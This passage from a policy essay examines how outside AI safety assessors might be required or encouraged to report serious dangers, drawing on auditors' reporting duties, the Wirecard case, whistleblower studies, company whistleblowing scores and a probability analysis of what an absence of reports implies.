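Accountants also have an international code of ethics, which takes a middle course. Its rules on non-compliance with laws and regulations took effect in July 2017 and cover much more than false accounts, including breaches of public health and safety laws. An accountant who suspects a breach must look into it, raise it with management and, where appropriate, the board, and advise them to correct it. An auditor must then judge whether their response is adequate and whether further action is needed in the public interest.

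The accountant can report to an authority as one of the further steps available, but the code does not itself require it. She must consider how much harm the breach could do, whether any authority can investigate it, whether the law would protect her from liability and retaliation, and what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude. If she reports in good faith after weighing these factors, she does not violate the code's duty of confidentiality. When a breach is imminent and could cause substantial harm, she may go to an authority immediately.

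In a 2012 draft, the board that writes the code proposed requiring auditors to report certain suspected illegal acts to an authority. Many respondents objected, partly because legal protection varies so much between countries, and the board decided to permit reporting instead. Its list of considerations would suit AI assessors well because the accountant must check whether there is a competent recipient instead of assuming one.

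The code also requires an auditor who leaves over a breach to give the proposed successor the relevant facts on request, unless the law forbids it. A company therefore cannot count on its next auditor being unaware of the breach.

### How often auditors report

Auditors have made few reports under section 10A. *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the SEC had received six reports by December 1999, almost four years after the requirement took effect. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) put the total at 29 by May 2003, a period that included the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the figures, called them "abysmal" in a statement published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

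The low number of reports is probably in part a sign of success. The accountants' professional body told GAO that companies usually fix problems once their auditors raise them, which would mean the duty works mainly as a threat. That cannot be the whole explanation, because by May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for allegedly failing to report. Five ended with auditors accepting suspensions of between one and ten years, and one ended in fines.

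Most of the reports that did arrive were useful. The SEC told GAO that it had investigated all 29. It had taken action against eight of the companies, was still actively investigating ten, and had closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had since fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction.

Auditors have thus filed few reports under Section 10A, while banks have filed a great many under their own rules, probably because their incentives differ. A bank can report a customer secretly and faces heavy fines if it does not. An auditor has to confront its client first and may lose the account, and the SEC brought no case over a missing report until October 2000. An AI assessor's position is much closer to the auditor's. Lawmakers should therefore worry more about assessors reporting too little than too much, at least if assessors must first warn the developer.

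Later figures are hard to find because the reports are confidential. The journalist Francine McKenna (2012) asked the SEC how many it had received between 2007 and September 2011, a period that covers the financial crisis. The SEC refused to release the records. It also found no record of bringing a case in those years against an auditor for failing to report under section 10A.

A wider measure is how often auditors expose fraud by any means. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed 10.5% of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, compared with 17% for employees and 13% each for the media and industry regulators. Auditors had better access to the evidence than almost anyone else, so access alone was not enough to make them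 expose fraud.

In the same study, half of the auditors that exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. The company usually ended the relationship, and Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that the auditors won new clients to make up for it. The figure of one half is based on only about sixteen auditors, but the gap is large. This finding supports the premise that dependence on the client discourages reporting, and it shows that the legal duty introduced in 1996 did not remove that dependence.

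One result is more encouraging for supporters of a duty. In October 2002 the auditing profession adopted a stronger standard on fraud, which required audit teams to discuss where fraud might occur, question management about it and plan their work around the answers. Auditors' share of fraud detections then rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues found no similar effect from the legal protection Congress gave employee whistleblowers that year. The comparison is suggestive, but the recent collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, must also have frightened other firms. The new standard was also mainly about looking for fraud rather than reporting it. An AI assessor under a duty to report has a reason not to look too closely, so a duty to report should come with a duty to investigate.

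*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), a later study by the same researchers, used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud auditors miss. Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed companies, had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for existing problems. The researchers compared the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at companies that had used other auditors. Assuming that fraud had been equally common in both groups, they concluded that audits in normal times expose at most 29% of the frauds that this closer scrutiny would reveal. Having a second assessor examine the same systems may therefore uncover more than placing a stricter duty on the first.

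The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors, proposed a wider duty, under which auditors would have to identify the laws whose breach could materially affect a company's accounts and look for signs of such breaches. Its staff reviewed the research and found that auditors have "ample disincentives and limited incentives" to deal with lawbreaking by clients (PCAOB, 2023). An auditor who does so may lose the client, face unpleasant meetings with its managers, or be criticized by her own supervisor for spending time on a suspicion that proves unfounded.

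The obvious objection to the proposal was that auditors may not be competent to recognise legal violations. Sidley's *PCAOB Closes Comment Period on Proposal to Expand Auditor Responsibility* (2023) points out that the existing standard presumes they lack a sufficient basis for recognising many of them. The board set the proposal aside after the 2024 presidential election, though Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time* (2026) reports that the board has asked the public whether to revive it. Ruth can recognise a dangerous weakness far more reliably than a breach of SB 53, so a duty to report for AI assessors like her should depend on the danger, not on whether the developer has broken a law.

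### What EY knew about Wirecard

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of the cash in its accounts probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days. The accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for about ten years.

According to the *Financial Times*, an EY employee told the firm in May 2016 that senior Wirecard managers might have committed fraud in connection with the purchase of businesses in India, and that one of them had tried to bribe an auditor there. EY's fraud specialists investigated the claims in an inquiry called Project Ring, which ended in 2018 with important questions unanswered. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for 2016, 2017 and 2018 without qualification.

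The warning concerned the Indian businesses, while the missing money was supposedly in a trustee's accounts in Asia, so a proper inquiry in 2016 might not have uncovered the main fraud. It would still have given EY a strong reason to distrust what Wirecard's managers said. The *Financial Times* also reported that for three years EY relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard, and did not ask the Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. Investigators for a German parliamentary committee concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied too readily on managers' assurances. EY has said that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

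EY was under a duty for much of this time. Since June 2016, EU law has required auditors who suspect fraud at a listed company to tell the company and invite it to investigate. They must inform the authorities if the company does not investigate. The wording does not clearly cover a company that allows an inquiry and then lets it lapse. Section 10A is better drafted on this point, because its test is whether the company has taken timely and appropriate action.

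The employee who wrote in 2016 did what a duty on individuals would have demanded. The warning failed at a higher level of the firm, which had a large client to keep. An assessing organisation could guard against this by giving such warnings to someone who is not involved in the relationship with the developer, and requiring that person to approve the final report.

An auditor's refusal eventually brought Wirecard down. In April 2020, after a special audit, KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's business. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, then declined to approve the accounts for 2019. A listed company cannot operate for long without approved accounts. AI assessors have no comparable power, because developers can generally release a model without an outsider's approval.

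### What carries over to AI

Some features of the auditors' system depend on institutions that AI does not yet have, but others need only a contract.

| Feature of financial auditing | Position in AI | Could it carry over now? |
|---|---|---|
| One-day deadlines for the board and the auditor | An assessment agreement can set deadlines | Yes |
| Resignation does not end the duty | An agreement can provide for this | Yes |
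| Public notice when an auditor leaves | Developers can end an assessment quietly | Yes, by contract |
| Departing auditor informs the successor | Confidentiality terms would have to allow it | Yes, by contract |
| Immunity from private lawsuits | A contract binds only the parties | Only in part, without a statute |
| Settled standards for what counts as serious | Few agreed methods or thresholds | Not yet |
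| Companies must have an auditor | Most assessments are voluntary | Only where the law requires them |
| A regulator with clear powers and expert staff | The AI Office has powers but few staff; American states have less expertise | In Europe, in part |

Public notice of an assessor's departure deserves more attention. According to GAO, a listed company must announce when its auditor resigns or is dismissed, and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The SEC received about 2,800 announcements of auditor changes in fiscal year 2002 and used them to look for cases in which an auditor should have reported but had not. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for companies to drop a critical evaluator quietly, and officials could see that a dispute had occurred without understanding its technical details.

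The lack of standards is the hardest problem. Accountants have decades of practice in judging what is material to a company's accounts, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a weakness in monitoring software is serious enough to report. Punishing an assessor for misjudging an undefined threshold would be unfair, and would drive careful people out of a small profession. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could write the missing test and enforce it against assessing organisations.

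The sensible course is to introduce the duty in two stages. Assessing organisations should accept now, in their agreements and professional standards, a duty to tell the developer's board about any serious danger that has not been fixed. This does not need a competent regulator, and it requires little more of developers than the voluntary escalation that Charnock and colleagues already recommend. Reports to government should remain optional but protected while assessments are voluntary. They should become compulsory only where the law requires the assessment, a standard defines which findings must be reported, and the regulator can order a test. Even then, penalties should fall on organisations that wilfully stay silent, and on individuals only if they helped to conceal a danger.

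Under the first stage, Ruth's nonprofit employer would have had to write to the board's safety committee once the senior officer offered a five-week repair without precautions, regardless of what it hoped for from next year's agreement. If the committee then accepted the delay, the nonprofit would still have been free to stop there. Under the second stage, the committee would have had one business day to notify the regulator, and the nonprofit would have had to send its own report by the end of the following day if it received no copy of the notice. Ruth would have met her own duty weeks earlier, when she reported the failed retest to her manager in writing. Neither stage would have required anyone to report Daniel's transfer, so Daniel would still decide whether to report it.

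## How organisations can encourage assessors to speak up

An assessor who has a right, or even a duty, to report may still decide to keep quiet. Both the developer and the assessing organisation can influence that decision. Research on earlier whistleblowers suggests how, though very little of it concerns outsiders like Ruth.

### Why people report

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They used interviews and press reports to record dozens of facts about each case, including what seemed to have motivated the whistleblower and what had held them back. Where the evidence was incomplete, they gave a range. For example, fear of retaliation was clearly a concern for 43% of the whistleblowers and may have been for as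 many as 83%.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Between 40% and 83% were held back by doubt that anyone would act on a report. Fear of retaliation and social pressure were about as common. A developer can probably remove this doubt more easily than the fear of retaliation. It cannot prove in advance that it will never retaliate, but it can show an assessor what it did about the last concern it received.

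Fear of retaliation was well founded, since between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered it and about half had their careers damaged. Yet only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of them lost it. Beri and Baker suspect the number is low because anonymous cases seldom become famous enough to appear on lists of whistleblowers, and because distress clouded some people's judgement. They still recommend anonymous reporting.

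Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation concerned or to another internal party, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside. Similarly, the SEC reports that about three quarters of its award recipients first raised the matter internally, and a journalist writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with tried an official channel before they approached the media or legislators. Whoever hears a concern first therefore has a good chance of settling it.

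The main weakness of the 30 cases is that they cover only people who reported. If 87% of the colleagues who kept quiet were just as morally troubled, moral concern would not explain who reports. Beri and Baker collected what they could about silent colleagues, but the information was too sparse to publish. The study may understate the effect of fear, because the most frightened people never became whistleblowers. It may also overstate how often retaliation occurs, because a dismissal helps make a case famous. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they exposed.

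Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can also observe the people who stay silent. In a laboratory study published in 2020, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo let participants report a simulated manager who broke the law at the public's expense. Participants reported more often when they could earn a reward. The prospect of public judgement also encouraged reporting if the public understood the harm, but discouraged it if the public did not. An assessor who reports a flaw in monitoring software can expect few outsiders to understand it, so approval from her own organisation may matter more.

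In another experiment from 2020, by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, participants who could obtain protection easily made more truthful reports but also more false ones, and the participants playing prosecutors had less reason to investigate. Stricter protection, which depended on the facts, reduced the problem. The problem is less of a worry with a finding like Ruth's, which another engineer can check by repeating her test, than with a complaint about somebody's motives.

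### Whether to pay for reports

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. Beri and Baker want a similar programme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage, because people in the industry may give up lucrative careers by reporting. Only four people in their sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence about whether rewards work. Beri and Baker rely mainly on economic theory, the SEC's record and a review of experiments.

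Real frauds also provide some evidence. In a study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, compared with only 14% in industries without that possibility. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large.

One objection to paying for reports is that money attracts false ones. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker answer that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as officials rarely act on them. That requires enough officials to sort through the tips, which the European AI Office may not have. Another objection is that payment could weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. The experimental evidence is mixed, although Butler and his colleagues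 found no substantial effect of this kind.

American law restricts rewards for people whose job is to find wrongdoing. An outside auditor generally cannot collect an SEC award for reporting a client's violation that she found during a legally required audit. The SEC's rules also generally exclude internal auditors, compliance staff, and employees of firms that a company hires to do such work or to investigate possible violations. These people already have a professional reason to report, and a reward could tempt them to bypass the company or wait for the penalty to grow.

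Under exceptions in the SEC's rules, internal auditors, compliance staff and outside investigators may qualify for an award if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They may also qualify if 120 days have passed since they reported the problem to a supervisor or a suitable senior officer. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had failed to act on an internal report.

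A programme for AI could copy these exceptions, but it would need a shorter wait. Ruth's concern is about software meant to monitor a model already in use, and 120 days would be far too long to leave that concern unaddressed.

Rewards suit nonprofit evaluators badly for other reasons too. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results, which would include a share of a penalty. Daniel might hesitate to show Ruth the logs if he thought she could earn a large reward from them. A developer could also dismiss her finding as an attempt to collect a reward. There may be no penalty to share, since many of the dangers an assessor finds break no law. Even if there were a penalty, 30% of the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53 would be $300,000, little more than half the self-reported median annual pay of an engineer at Anthropic.

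Developers' employees have a stronger case for rewards than assessors do, because they have more to lose. For assessors, a better option than rewards would be a fund that paid legal costs and replaced a year's lost salary, whether or not an authority imposed a penalty. Donors could finance it, and trustees from outside the assessing organisations could decide on claims. This would reduce the financial loss from reporting without giving an assessor a financial interest in what she found. Nobody has tested such a fund with AI assessors, so the proposal is a judgement about incentives.

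### Six measures, from the first meeting onwards

The developer should encourage assessors to speak up from their first meeting. A senior manager from outside the team under review should invite them to raise any serious concern, including one outside their agreed scope, and explain how to do so. The team's engineers should be in the room, so that Daniel hears from his own management that he may answer Ruth's questions candidly. The manager should also describe a past concern and what the company changed because of it, or admit that there is no example yet.

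Ruth's director needs to give her a similar invitation in private. He could tell her that the nonprofit would rather lose next year's agreement than keep quiet about a serious danger. She would have more reason to believe him if the nonprofit's board had already agreed to this in writing and set aside money to cover the loss.

There is some direct evidence that people need an invitation to speak up. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign post by AIWI, quotes an insider who knew little about the company's whistleblowing procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels. AIWI chose these two people to quote, and no study has measured whether an invitation leads assessors to report more.

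Next, each organisation should name a contact outside the team under review. Assessors should meet this person before they have anything to report, because it is harder to take bad news to a stranger. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes one arrangement, in which reports about breaches of Anthropic's safety framework go to its Responsible Scaling Officer and reports about that officer go to the company's president. The policy seems to let evaluation organisations use this channel, though AIWI was still seeking to confirm the scope. The nonprofit's own contact should have no part in negotiating with the developer.

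The evidence that a named contact helps is indirect. Many whistleblowers report internally first and then externally, which suggests that the first report often fails, but the cases do not show that a better contact would have stopped them from going outside. A poor choice of contact could make matters worse, and Transformer criticises OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team.

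The third measure is an independent adviser. At the start of each project, the nonprofit should pay for a few hours of a lawyer's time for every assessor, and the assessor should choose the lawyer. If everyone has an introductory meeting, a later call to the lawyer attracts less attention. Beri and Baker recommend an advice service because possible breaches of AI rules may be hard to recognise and whistleblowers are often distressed. They cite a study of 26 people who reported fraud by pharmaceutical companies, half of whom had stress-related health problems. This shows a need for support, but neither study tested whether advice changes what people do.

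When the assessment ends, the nonprofit should interview every assessor separately, away from the developer's offices and devices. Interviewing everyone means that nobody reveals a concern merely by attending. The interviewer, who should not be the assessor's manager, could ask:

- Did you see a serious problem that is missing from the report?
- Did anyone press you to soften a finding?
- Has anything happened to someone who helped you?
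- What should you have asked about, but didn't?

The developer should have someone from outside the team put similar questions to the staff who worked with the assessors. If asked what the assessors had missed, Daniel's replacement might mention the weakness in the second system. Both organisations should repeat the interviews some months later, because retaliation can come after the assessors have left. The case for exit interviews rests mostly on judgement, though experimental evidence, described below, supports asking people one at a time.

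Every concern should get a written answer, including those the organisation rejects. The answer should state what the organisation accepts, what it will do, who is responsible and by what date. If the organisation disagrees with the assessor, it should give a reason she can check. This measure best addresses assessors' doubt that anyone will act, which is one of the better-supported findings in the 30 cases. Whether it removes that doubt depends on what the organisation does next, since assessors who get a polite reply but see nothing fixed would learn that reporting is pointless.

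Finally, both organisations should publish statistics, such as how many concerns came from assessors, how many got an answer on time, how many led to a change, and how many people complained of retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Assessing organisations could ask their own people the same question.

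A rise in reports is not necessarily bad news. In a 2020 study of internal reporting systems at American companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This association does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits or reduced fines, but it gives developers a reason not to boast about a low number of reports.

Publishing complaint figures can reveal who complained when there are few assessors. If a developer hosts six assessors and announces one complaint, its managers may guess who made it. Several assessing organisations could instead pool their figures and publish them once a year, without naming the developer in any individual case.

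These measures would cost little compared with an embedded assessment, since most of the six involve only a conversation, a letter or a few hours of a lawyer's time. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions that extending whistleblower protection to contractors and third parties may require developers to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements.

### How companies score

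The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded governance and accountability, which includes a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Separately, the institute scored each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whom it protects and how quickly the company must respond.

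SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, looked only at published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture", meaning commitments that let staff raise concerns safely. The table combines both sets of results for the nine companies in the index.

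| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Speak-up commitments in safety framework | Published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | 90% | Yes, on breaches of its safety framework |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | 25% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | 10% or less | No |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | 10% or less | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 | Not rated | No |
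| xAI | F | 1.0 | 75% | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | Not rated | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | Not rated | No |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | Not rated | No |

xAI's results show how much a score depends on which documents the graders read. Stelling and colleagues gave it credit for promising whistleblower protection in its safety framework, including for reports to government agencies about imminent threats. The Future of Life Institute looked for the details of a working system, such as deadlines and impartial investigators, and gave no points where it found no information. A low score can therefore mean that a company has a poor system or that it has kept a better one private.

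Some of the detailed scores are more useful to assessors than the averages. Google and Meta scored 10, Anthropic 9 and OpenAI 7 on whom their policies protect. This criterion covers contractors, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower, so the scores are encouraging for both Ruth and Daniel. But all nine companies scored zero on checking for retaliation for a year after an investigation, and on having an outside body certify the system. All twelve frameworks that SaferAI examined scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic later committed to letting embedded evaluators publish without its editorial control.

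Both sets of scores mainly reflect what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's written commitments may not match its practice. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that stops a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from disparaging it. OpenAI's grade predates its dismissal of three safety researchers in October. An assessor deciding whether to trust a company should give more weight to how it has treated people who spoke up than to a difference of a few tenths of a point.

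Published statistics would help her do that, but none of the nine companies scored any points for measuring how well its system works. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the Future of Life Institute, so confidentiality is not a convincing reason to refuse. Anthropic has done part of this. AIWI reports that the company promised internal and external reviews of whether it complies with its policy, and had informally given METR some information about how much people used the system. Another AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name to Transformer, responded to the campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

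### What no reports would mean

A developer's published figures may show that assessors raised no serious concerns all year. This could mean that the developer had no serious problems, or that assessors saw one and kept quiet.

If three assessors see the same problem and each independently reports it with probability 0.3, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the chance of at least one report is 66%. If encouragement raises each person's probability to 0.6, the chance that all three stay silent falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6%, and the chance of at least one report rises to 94%. Without the encouragement, the organisation would need eight assessors to reach 94%.

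How reassuring the silence is also depends on how likely a problem was to begin with. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a serious problem that all three would have seen, and that nobody makes a false report. If each would have reported it with probability 0.3, silence lowers the chance of a problem only to 8%. If that probability is 0.6, the chance falls to about 2%.

These figures assume that each assessor decides independently, which is unlikely if all three work for the same nonprofit and fear losing the same agreement. In the extreme case, either all three report or none does. The chance of at least one report is then only 30%, the same as with one assessor.

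A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose the atmosphere is equally likely to be frightening or relaxed, and each assessor reports with probability 0.05 if it is frightening and 0.55 if it is relaxed. The average probability of reporting is still 0.3.

| How likely each assessor is to report | Chance of at least one report | Chance of a problem after silence, if it was 20% before |
|---|---|---|
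| 0.3, independently | 66% | 8% |
| 0.6, independently | 94% | 2% |
| 0.3 on average, with partly shared fears | 53% | 11% |
| 0.3, with all reporting or none | 30% | 15% |

In the case of partly shared fears, if there is a problem and nobody reports it, the chance that the atmosphere is frightening rises from 50% to 90%. The developer's record would look cleanest in the years when assessors were most afraid. Hiring more assessors from the same organisation would help only a little, because the same fear would silence them too. Removing the cause of the fear, or using assessors from an organisation that does not depend on the same developer, would help more.

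A larger team can also make each member less likely to act. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording of another participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. If five people each act independently with probability 0.31, at least one of them will go for help 84% of the time, about as often as one person alone.

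A dispute with a developer is very different from a medical emergency, but an assessor, like a bystander, could easily assume that someone else has already reported what they both saw. This is the best reason to interview assessors separately and to make one named person responsible for each concern.

Assessing organisations could also estimate how likely assessors are to report a serious problem by running a pooled anonymous survey. It would ask assessors whether they had seen such a problem in the past year and whether they had reported it. If 20 had seen one and six of them had reported it, the estimate would be 0.3. This would be rough, since some people would not admit to keeping quiet even anonymously, but it would help readers judge how strongly a year without reports suggests that assessors saw no serious problems.
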